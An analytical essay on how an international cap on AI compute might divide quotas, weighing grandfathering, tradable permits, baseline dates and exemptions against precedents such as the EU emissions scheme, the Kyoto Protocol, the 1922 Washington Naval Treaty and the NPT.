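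The EU changed the rules in 2013, and most electricity generators now have to buy their permits at auction, while manufacturers get free ones under benchmarks based on the most efficient tenth of plants. By then, the recession and cheap foreign credits had left a surplus of about 2 billion permits, which the EU later reduced. Christoph (2026) reports in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47 percent.

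The 1997 Kyoto Protocol showed how an old baseline can go wrong. It set most industrial countries' limits as a percentage of their 1990 emissions. Knight notes that most had to cut to 92 percent, while Australia could rise to 108 percent and Iceland to 110. Russia and Ukraine could stay at 100 percent, but their emissions had already fallen far below that because their industries collapsed after 1990. By 2012, surplus allowances across all countries totaled about 13 billion tonnes, most of them in Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine sold Japan some of its surplus, which it had done little to earn.

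A compute regime would probably have too few permits at first. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so a cap equal to the previous year's use would force a cut of about two-thirds. But individual companies could still end up with permits they don't need if they shrink or change their business after the baseline.

### When the division affects who uses the compute

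In the example, A, B, C and D end up using 25, 15, 5 and 5 units no matter how the authority divides the permits, because each buys or sells until one more unit is worth the market price to it. David Montgomery proved in 1972 that trade in a competitive permit market meets the cap at the lowest cost, whatever the initial division.

Bornstein and Bedi's model shows the same thing for a single AI company. The company gains from better performance but pays *a* for each operation and can buy or sell permits at price *b*. It chooses to use

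x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

operations, where *k* describes how quickly more compute reduces the model's errors. If *k* and *a* are both 1, a company with no permit system uses 1 unit. With a permit price of 3, it uses half a unit. The free quota doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects only how much the company trades. A company with a free quota of 0.8 sells 0.3, and one with 0.2 buys 0.3. Customers of both would face scarcer AI services, and probably higher prices, even if neither company had paid for its quota.

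For compute, several of the conditions behind this result are likely to fail. A competitive market needs many buyers and sellers, but a handful of companies use a large part of the world's AI chips. Robert Hahn showed in 1984 that when one company can influence the permit price, the outcome generally depends on how many permits it gets for free. A large AI company might also hold on to permits to keep a rival out. Suppose D would earn $6 billion from 5 units, but its entry would cost A $8 billion in lost business. A would refuse any price D would pay, even if A had no use for the permits.

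Governments would also restrict trade for security reasons. The United States, which already limits chip sales to China, would be unlikely to let American companies sell China the right to use more compute. In the example, if A and B couldn't trade, equal shares per person would leave B with 15 units more than it wants at the market price, while A could buy only from C. How much compute each rival country uses would then depend largely on its initial share.

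Carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the danger from compute depends on how someone uses it. Ten companies with 5 units each might train ten fairly harmless models, but one company that bought all 50 could train a much more capable one. Regulators would therefore need to combine tradable permits with a limit on the compute used in each training run.

#### Updating the shares

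Periodic updating would let newcomers earn a free quota, but it would also give companies a reason to keep their chips busy with work of little value, because each unit used this year would bring free permits next year. Böhringer and Lange (2005), in *On the design of optimal grandfathering schemes for emission allowances*, found that updating need not be inefficient if the total cap is fixed. The extra demand for permits raises their price until it cancels out the incentive to use more.

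Suppose using a unit this year is worth $1 billion and earns one free unit next year, and that companies value next year's money at 90 percent of this year's. If the price is the same every year, it is $1 billion ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $10 billion, because the buyer also gets the future quotas. The cap still holds, and the permits still go to those who value them most. But D would now need $50 billion instead of $5 billion to buy its first 5 units, which could keep out a newcomer that can't borrow that much.

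The result holds only if everyone earns future permits from past use at the same rate. If incumbents got a better rate, they would outbid newcomers even when their work was less valuable. The result also depends on a closed system. If companies could buy extra permits from outside at a fixed price, the permit price couldn't rise to cancel out the incentive to use more compute to earn future permits, and companies would use too much.

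### Whether past use creates a claim

Most of the philosophical debate about past-use quotas concerns greenhouse gases. The political philosopher Simon Caney wrote in 2009 that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended grandfathering. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, offered a qualified defence based on John Locke's theory of property in land. The argument has four premises:

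1. The atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions was once an open resource that hardly anyone used.
2. Early industrial countries put it to productive use, took no more than they could use, and left enough for everyone else.
3. Using an open resource in this way creates a claim to go on using it, as clearing unowned land does.
4. When the resource becomes scarce, newcomers have to buy a share from existing users.

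Some critics object that nobody can own a piece of the atmosphere. Bovens responds by comparing it to an overfished lake. Nobody can fence off the fish, but the community can still give each boat a quota that reflects its owner's investment. Another objection is that countries kept emitting long after their emissions became harmful. Bovens accepts that they have no claim to this later growth and may owe others compensation for it, but he thinks their earlier investments still deserve some weight.

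However, Bovens thinks it would border on "moral madness" to fix the emissions of Americans and Indians at a ratio of 100 to 1 because that was once the ratio. A newcomer who can't get a licence for a lake full of pleasure boats loses little and can find another hobby, but a poor country without emission rights loses far more because it can't industrialise. Bovens draws on Robert Nozick's example of a desert where every well but one dries up by bad luck. The owner of the last well may not charge whatever he likes, because a claim that was fair at first can lapse if it later leaves others badly off. Bovens therefore supports quotas that start out unequal and steadily converge, with financial help from rich countries.

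Caney objects mainly that dividing emissions by past use would deny poor countries the development they need to meet their people's basic needs. Eric Neumayer, an environmental economist, points out that global warming makes others worse off, which Nozick's own theory forbids. Knight rejects the third premise because early users had an opportunity to claim a share that people born later never had, and because nothing about emitting carbon should earn anyone a right to emit more. *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017) also argues that Bovens's justification fails.

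Knight still defends a moderate version of grandfathering. He counts past emissions as one reason among others for a larger quota, because people have come to depend on emitting that much. Suppose two equally well-off people emit 6 and 3 tonnes, and their total has to fall to 5. After each has received 2 tonnes, one remains. Without that tonne, the high emitter has to cut by two-thirds and the low emitter by one-third, so it probably does more good for the high emitter. Knight accepts that basic needs can outweigh past emissions, and that rich countries would still have to cut deeply. He also criticises the use of a single baseline year, since an unusually warm winter that year could permanently reduce a country's quota.

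Caney and Knight also discuss the more practical argument that rich countries won't sign an agreement without grandfathering. Both say this could justify accepting such a deal but wouldn't make it fair. Knight compares accepting it to paying protection money.

### Which premises hold for compute

The premise about an open resource needs adjusting, because companies own the chips they buy. A cap would instead divide the amount of AI computing that the world can tolerate. Bovens's argument can accommodate this, since he also considers farming that spoils recreation for people in a nearby city. The farmers don't stop anyone else from farming, but the harm to third parties limits how much farming there can be.

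It is harder to show that early users left enough for everyone else. American export controls have kept Chinese companies from legally buying many of the best chips since October 2022. China's small share is partly a result of these controls, so under Bovens's own argument China could reasonably reject any baseline set after that date. An earlier baseline would avoid this problem but would ignore most of the investment that the rule is meant to recognize.

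The condition that nobody takes more than they can use may not hold for some chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. Most of the rest had probably not been installed yet, but a quota based on ownership would also reward a company that stockpiled chips.

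Respect for past investment supports only a short transition, because AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas industrial countries built their economies around fossil fuels over two centuries. If a quota exists to let owners recover what they spent on chips, they have little claim to it once the chips have worn out. The shares in Bovens's proposal could then converge to their final level in perhaps five years.

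Knight's argument about dependence applies better to inference than to training, because millions of people rely on models that companies already run, while nobody yet depends on one that hasn't been trained. The argument is also about users rather than countries. Many users of American models live abroad, so a cut in the American quota would hurt them too. Whether poorer countries could manage with a small quota depends on how freely they could buy AI services from others. If they could, they would be more like the person without a boat. If AI became essential to their economies and other countries could cut it off, they would be more like the countries that couldn't industrialise.

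### Proposals for quotas and tradable permits

Researchers have discussed dividing compute for several years, but few have said who should get how much. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that allocating compute could serve to redistribute AI development between countries or change its overall pace, among other aims. Belfield would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of AI. This sets a condition for access but no quotas, so certified countries with the most money could still buy the most chips. Under the Compute Pause Button, if every chip of the same type got the same budget of operations, each owner's quota would depend on the chips it owned. In practice, this would share out compute by past use.

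The most detailed plan for a total cap is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario presented as a recommendation. In this "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that under the plan, countries cap their production of robots and compute, auction tradable permits to companies, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to the paper, this is equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, but would probably be harder to evade than a tax because companies have to buy the permits before they build.

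Plan A's auctions would divide permits among companies, but countries would still need to agree on their national caps. The scenario lets production grow at most fourfold a year and gives the United States a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, about 250 times the world's stock at the end of 2025. If every country could grow fourfold from its own starting point, their shares would never change, so a common growth limit would also share out quotas by past use. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, predicts the robot cap will be the hardest part to negotiate. The reviewer expects the United States to object to shares based on existing robots, and notes that equal shares per person would reduce China's lead. For compute, the interests are reversed, because the United States has the larger stock and China has more people. Using past shares for both robots and compute would let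 China keep its lead in robots and the United States keep its lead in compute, which might make a deal easier to accept.

Christoph proposes capping the total compute for high-stakes training runs and issuing tradable permits within that cap. A developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. If its risk factor were 0.8, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need permits for only 8 × 10^25 FLOP. This rewards safety work but loosens the cap, because if every developer earned a factor of 0.8, they could together use 25 percent more compute than the stated total. Christoph would use auction revenue to help poorer countries pay for audits and evaluations. Christoph also acknowledges that developers might split their work into smaller runs to avoid needing permits.

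Bornstein and Bedi would limit inference instead of training, mainly to save energy and help smaller companies. They would give permits away because they fear companies would otherwise move abroad. They consider equal quotas unfair to companies with many users, so they choose benchmarking instead. They measure a company's output by the operations it performs and set the benchmark as electricity per operation. A company that doubled its operations would therefore qualify for twice as many permits, so the formula alone wouldn't cap the total. Like updating, it would also give companies an incentive to use more. Their model leaves out this incentive because it treats the free quota as fixed.

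A regulator could also divide compute by purpose. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project to reserve minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research. Gan's reference company uses 50 percent of its compute for making models more capable, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. In a scenario that starts with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, moving some of the customers' compute to safety research early on reduces the risk to 51 percent. These figures follow from assumptions about risk and aren't forecasts, but they suggest that how a company uses its quota, which a past-use rule doesn't change, could matter as much as the quota's size.

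### What a past-use rule would fix in place

Quotas based on current shares would leave the United States with most of the world's compute. The table compares the shares in the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* with equal shares per person.

| | Share of AI compute | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 75% | 4% |
| China | 15% | 17% |
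| European Union | 5% | 5–6% |
| Everyone else | about 5% | 73% |

The EU would get about the same quota under either rule. India and most of Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia would get almost nothing under a past-use rule.

China's share depends heavily on how one measures it. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Including its central estimate of smuggled chips would raise the share to 8 or 9 percent. Under a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents, China would get about half a million with a 5 percent share and 1.5 million with a 15 percent share. China would have to admit to the smuggled chips to get credit for them, and the United States would probably refuse to count them.

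Negotiators would also have to decide whether quotas go to the companies that own chips or those that use them. An ownership rule would give OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their chips, almost no quota and leave them dependent on companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A rule based on use would make OpenAI and Anthropic among the largest quota holders. The next table applies a use-based rule to the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It assumes a cap of 8 million H100-equivalents, half of what was operating at the end of 2025.

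| Developer | Use in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Quota | Quota if use was at the low or high end of the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 870,000 | 630,000 to 1.09 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 790,000 | 500,000 to 1.27 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 600,000 | 420,000 to 860,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 500,000 | 300,000 to 820,000 |
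| SpaceXAI | 620,000 | 310,000 | 280,000 to 350,000 |

These five developers would get about 38 percent of the total. Because OpenAI's use is uncertain, its quota alone could vary by more than 450,000 H100-equivalents, or about $14 billion worth of chips at MIRI's price. An authority would need audited records, and companies would have a strong incentive to inflate their use before the baseline.

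The choice of baseline date would also shift large amounts of compute between companies. Figures in Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* imply that a baseline at the end of 2025 instead of early 2024 would give the five largest owners another 8 percent of the total, or 800,000 H100-equivalents under a cap of 10 million. OpenAI's use grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, so an early baseline would give it a much smaller quota than a late one.

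SpaceX has since begun renting out some of its data-centre capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. A quota based on use in December 2025 could give SpaceX permits for compute it no longer uses itself. It could then sell those permits to Anthropic, much as Ukraine sold its surplus to Japan.

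## Whether exemptions reward those who raced

Critics of grandfathering object that it gives companies and governments a reason to acquire more models and chips before the regime begins. An exemption raises the value of whatever exists at the cut-off, because nobody can legally make more of it afterwards. Developers and governments can foresee this, so they train models and buy chips faster while the regime is still under discussion, which speeds up the development it was meant to restrain.

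The argument fails if the exempt assets turn out to be worth little, if the people who could hurry don't expect a licensing regime, or if they are already going as fast as they can.

### When haste pays

A developer gains from hurrying if

p × V > C

Here *p* is the chance that a regime with an exemption begins before the developer would otherwise have finished, *V* is the extra value of having an exempt model, and *C* is the extra cost of finishing early.

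Suppose a company could finish a model three months early by spending another $200 million. If the model were exempt, it would earn an extra $500 million a year for four years, or $2 billion in all. Hurrying pays if the chance of the licensing regime starting in those three months is above 10 percent. The company risks only the extra $200 million, because it will have a model to sell whether or not the regime arrives.

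At present that chance is very small. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. But once governments announce a starting date, *p* rises to nearly 1, and developers can benefit from rushing even when it is very expensive. The staged path to adoption in MIRI's *Summary* would give them this kind of warning long in advance.

The leading laboratories already compete for customers, so they have probably used most of the easy ways to go faster. Governments and companies with spare money have more room to speed up, particularly by stockpiling chips, which Barnett warns states might do. A laboratory could also postpone its safety tests until after the cut-off if the rule requires only that the model exist by then.

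Quotas based on past use create a stronger rivalry, because one party's larger share leaves less for the others. The table again shows parties A, B and C, which used 60, 30 and 10 units of compute.

| What happens | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hurries | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| B doubles its use before the baseline | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| A and B both double | 63% | 32% | 5% |
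| All three double | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| B doubles, but the baseline is a five-year average and B doubled only in the last year | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| B doubles after a cut-off that came before the announcement | 60% | 30% | 10% |

With a cap of 50 units and a price of $1 billion per unit, doubling would raise B's quota from 15 units to 23.1, a gain of $8.1 billion. If B thought the chance of a regime was one in four, it could spend up to about $2 billion on expanding faster. A would lose 6.9 units, so it has a reason to double too. If A and B both doubled and C couldn't afford to, C would lose almost half its share. If all three doubled, their shares would not change, but twice as much compute would be in use, and a cap defined as half of baseline use would also be twice as high.

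If the cut-off date falls before the announcement, B's expansion earns it no extra units. B would still get 15 units and would have to cut its use by three-quarters instead of half. But the cut-off has to come before B expects a regime, which may be long before any government announces one. A company that guesses in 2026 that a later law will count models from 2027 can start rushing to build them immediately.

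### Battleships in 1921

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how this worked among rival states. When the conference opened on 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates with a detailed plan. Under it, the United States, Britain and Japan would build no new capital ships for ten years and would scrap 66, totalling 1,878,043 tons, according to the Associated Press's *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921).

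A simple halt would have let each country keep the ships it was already building. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* observed that America wanted to "antedate" the halt by scrapping those ships too. Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, put American spending on them at more than $330 million, and some were over 60 percent complete. The plan also limited smaller warships, but a country could finish any whose keel it had laid by 11 November, the day before the speech announcing the plan, so no country could rush to lay more keels after hearing it.

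However, the plan's ratio between the navies did reward earlier building. A half-finished ship counted as half a ship, according to the Australian Press Association, even if its owner then had to scrap it. Hughes reasoned that there was no alternative except "competition in production or stopping where we are", according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. With unfinished ships counted this way, Japan had barely more than half of America's strength, but Hughes offered it 60 percent.

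Japan's main objection concerned one battleship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as launched but unfinished, while Japanese newspapers insisted that it was already in service. The navy had commissioned it on 24 October, 19 days before the conference. Hansard (1921) records that in February the British government expected Japan to complete the ship by the middle of the year, which suggests that it was delayed rather than rushed to beat the cut-off.

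Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up an older ship, and the United States and Britain demanded compensation. The treaty let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones, in exchange for scrapping six older ships between them. The three navies ended up with 48 capital ships instead of the 50 in Hughes's plan, but five of the 48 were modern ships that the plan would have ruled out. An exemption for one asset can therefore lead to exemptions for several others.

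Britain came closest to building up its position for the negotiations. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, Britain formalised orders for four huge ships a few weeks before the conference, purely as bargaining chips. The Treasury did not intend to pay for them, but Britain could offer to cancel them as a sacrifice. A government negotiating over AI could do the same with data centres it never expected to build.

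### A past cut-off and a future one

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974, so the treaty does not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state. The United States and the Soviet Union included the cutoff date in the drafts they presented in August 1967, after it had passed. Countries therefore had no reason to rush a test to gain legal status, although few were close enough to try.

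The American ban on assault weapons shows how production can rise before an exemption's cut-off date. Congress debated the ban during 1993 and 1994, and it exempted guns made before it took effect on 13 September 1994. Roth and Koper (1999), in *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*, estimated that annual output of five groups of these guns and their legal substitutes rose from an average of 91,000 in 1989–93 to about 204,000 in 1994. A general boom in gun sales can't explain the rise, because output of two brands of cheap pistol that the ban didn't cover fell by 35 percent.

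The speculators did badly. The price of AR-15 rifles at least doubled in the year before the ban, then fell to near its 1992 level and stayed there until at least mid-1996. Manufacturers had made too many exempt guns and had also found ways to sell slightly altered versions that were legal. An exemption therefore doesn't guarantee a profit, but people who expect a profit may still rush to qualify.

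The larger stock of exempt guns didn't immediately lead to more crime. Police requests to trace assault weapons fell by 20 percent in 1995, and Roth and Koper attribute about half of that drop to an overall fall in gun crime. They infer that dealers and collectors were holding most of the exempt guns. That is less reassuring for AI, because companies that hurry to finish a model will want to use it.

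### Catch histories and chip orders

Fishing quotas often depend on how much each boat or country caught in earlier years, which gives fishers a reason to catch more before the authorities divide the stock. Alaska's halibut managers guarded against this when they introduced individual quotas in 1995. They based each owner's quota on the owner's best five years from 1984 to 1990, so catching more after 1990 did not increase it and a single exceptional year had limited effect.

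The countries that fish north-east Atlantic mackerel had no such agreed baseline. In the late 2000s the fish moved north-west, and Iceland's catch rose from about 4,000 tonnes in 2006 to more than 110,000 in 2008. The Faroe Islands, whose share was about 5 percent under the old arrangement, set their own quota at 150,000 tonnes for 2011. In 2014 the EU and Norway agreed to give them 12.6 percent. The Faroese had a stronger claim by then because more of the fish were in their waters, but catching more before the agreement didn't harm their case. Meanwhile, the countries together caught more than scientists advised.

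American export controls on AI chips in effect include an exemption, because a Chinese company may keep the chips it received before a new restriction. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter controls. About 100,000 A800 chips, worth about $1 billion, were due that year and the rest in 2024. The United States restricted the A800 in October 2023, before much of the order could be delivered.

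The pattern recurred in early 2025 with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year. In April the American government began requiring a licence to export it. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter and could not deliver another $2.5 billion worth.

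The companies also placed these orders because demand for AI was rising everywhere, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 increased it in China. Nobody has published an estimate of how many chips they would have bought without the fear of controls. But their managers clearly followed American policy and could place large orders within months, so stockpiling before an international regime is quite likely.

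### Exemptions as the price of agreement

Defenders can accept all this and still argue that there would be no agreement without exemptions. A state can't be bound by a treaty it refuses to sign, so the United States and China each have a veto. Hughes told the conference that no naval power should have to make sacrifices alone, and that a fair agreement had to take existing strength into account. The United States would refuse to switch off its best models while China kept its own.

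How much the United States would give up depends on its lead over China. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Raschka measured a three-month gap in December 2026, but that leaves out unreleased models, so it probably understates the lead. The lead in computing power is much larger. The United States has about five times China's capacity, according to the Paris Peace Forum's figures.

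A country that is behind can gain from a freeze that also binds the leader. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a smaller fleet partly because the Americans would have to shrink theirs. China could reason the same way if it expected America's extra chips to widen the gap. If it expected to catch up within a year, it would see a freeze as a way to keep it behind. The same estimate of America's lead can therefore support accepting or rejecting a freeze, depending on whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

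Another defence is that an exempt model loses value as it ages, but a cap would slow that loss because nobody could train a rival of the same size. Without a cap, a Chinese laboratory matches an American model after about seven months. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, developers under MIRI's cap would need about two to seven years to match an exempt model trained with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly the frontier in mid-2026 if Epoch AI's growth trend held.

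An exemption could turn a lead of months into a lead of years, although China's exempt models would be only slightly worse. Scher and colleagues nevertheless list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. The lead could last longer and still be lost, since the exemption protects it at first but the cap prevents the United States from renewing it.

The naval case also shows that a leader will sometimes give up part of its position. Britain had the world's largest navy and accepted equality with the United States, while the Americans abandoned a building programme that would have given them the strongest battle fleet. All the main parties wanted to cut naval spending. AI companies are under less pressure to cut spending because their existing models, unlike battleships, bring in revenue.

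### Incumbents, newcomers and excluded states

Critics also say that exemptions undermine the cap even if nobody races beforehand. One worry is that the owners of exempt models would face no serious new competitors, so they could charge more and improve their models less. They would also have money to lobby to keep the exemption. But those owners would have a reason to defend the cap too, which would give the regime some powerful supporters.

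A cap could also block a safer product. A newcomer might know how to use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that is much harder to misuse than today's. Under MIRI's draft, the newcomer would need a special exception, while an older company could go on selling a less secure model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Strict rules for new products could keep worse ones in service, as with coal plants under New Source Review.

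The 1921 naval plan partly addressed this problem by letting a country lay down a replacement once a ship was 17 years old, as long as it scrapped the old ship when the new one was ready. An AI authority could likewise let a developer train one model above the cap for each exempt model it retired. If training efficiency tripled each year, matching a two-year-old model would take only a ninth of its original compute. The authority would have to limit the developer to that amount, or the new model would be more capable than the old one. A newcomer with no old model to retire would have to buy one from an incumbent.

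#### How states responded to the nuclear line

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members, a division that still exists. India's governments have long called this discriminatory. The treaty has about 190 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

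The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and there are nine today. But the treaty didn't achieve this alone. The United States protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop their weapons programmes. Members also got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear states promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

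Many states without nuclear weapons think the five haven't kept that promise. In 2017 a group of them negotiated a treaty banning the weapons. Finke reports that it has 95 signatories, none of them nuclear-armed. Excluded states can therefore protest for decades without changing the exempt states' position.

A strict cut-off date also makes it harder for latecomers to join. India, Pakistan and Israel can join the NPT only by giving up their weapons, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. A country that trained a prohibited AI model after the cut-off would face a similar demand, but it couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy. Drafters would need some way to admit such a country with its model under supervision, though generous terms would encourage others to train first and join later.

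Countries could resent being excluded from AI more than being excluded from nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons are expensive to keep and earn nothing, whereas businesses can use an exempt model every day. Open-weight models reduce this exclusion, but countries without enough chips would still depend on others to run them.

Japan accepted its lower naval ratio in 1922, but a younger group of officers resented it and demanded something closer to equality. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired two years later. The ratio gave opponents of the treaty a grievance they could keep using, though the Depression and the growing power of the military also contributed to Japan's withdrawal.

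### Remedies and their cost in participation

The next table uses the company from the first example, which hurries if it thinks the chance of a regime is above 10 percent.

| Remedy | Effect on the reason to hurry | Who is most likely to object |
|---|---|---|
| Early cut-off | Removes it, if nobody expected the regime by then | Fast-growing companies and owners of unfinished models |
| Exemption that expires after one year | The company hurries only above 40 percent | Operators with no permitted replacement |
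| Fee of $1 billion for the exemption | The company hurries only above 20 percent | The leading state, which has the most to pay for |
| Shared access to exempt models | Followers gain less from having their own | The leading state, which would have to serve its rivals |
| Equal ceilings | An advantage above the ceiling is worth nothing | The leading state |

A backdated cut-off imposes losses on people who acted lawfully, and they may fight it. The quota programme for Pacific whiting, a fish caught off the American west coast, began in 2011 but largely ignored boats' catches after 2003. Companies that had entered or expanded after that year sued. A court told the regulator to reconsider, the regulator kept the early dates, and an appeals court upheld them in 2016. States can't be overruled in this way, so a government whose companies had grown quickly since the cut-off could refuse to join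 an international compute quota. That government might be either the United States or China. An average over several years would probably be easier to accept than one early date, though it would still reward haste to some extent.

Developers who expected an exemption to be extended would rush to qualify for it just as they would for a permanent one. Companies usually replace their models within a year or two, so an expiry date would normally be a small burden. Under a cap, though, they may have no replacement as good, and governments would come under pressure to extend the exemption when it ran out. Developers are more likely to believe an expiry date will hold if the operator can keep the model in use by passing a safety evaluation.

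A fee can take away part of the profit from an exemption without taking the model out of use. Its effect on participation depends on who gets the money. A fee of $1,000 a year on each of 20 million exempt H100-equivalents worldwide would raise $20 billion a year, about $15 billion of it from the United States. Congress would probably object if that money went to an international fund. If each government kept the fees from its own companies, the United States would lose nothing overall, but poorer countries would gain nothing.

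Shared access could attract countries that have no frontier models. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and the use of AI infrastructure. The promise has to be dependable, and the nuclear precedent is mixed. The United States had contracted to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station until 1993, but stopped after Congress tightened the conditions in 1978. Given this history, or the American restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026, a country might still want its own model. Hosting copies in several countries would make access harder to cut off, but would also give more people a chance to steal the weights.

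MIRI's cap on new training is already the same for every country, but countries' existing models and chips are unequal. Removing that inequality with equal ceilings would be expensive for the leader. If the United States had to cut its share of the 20 million H100-equivalents from 75 percent to China's 15 percent, it would give up 12 million, worth about $360 billion at MIRI's price. It might agree if it feared the technology more than losing its lead, or if the ceiling came down in stages while inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to its own limit. In 1921 the Americans offered to scrap ships they were still paying for, but they asked Japan to accept a smaller fleet in return.
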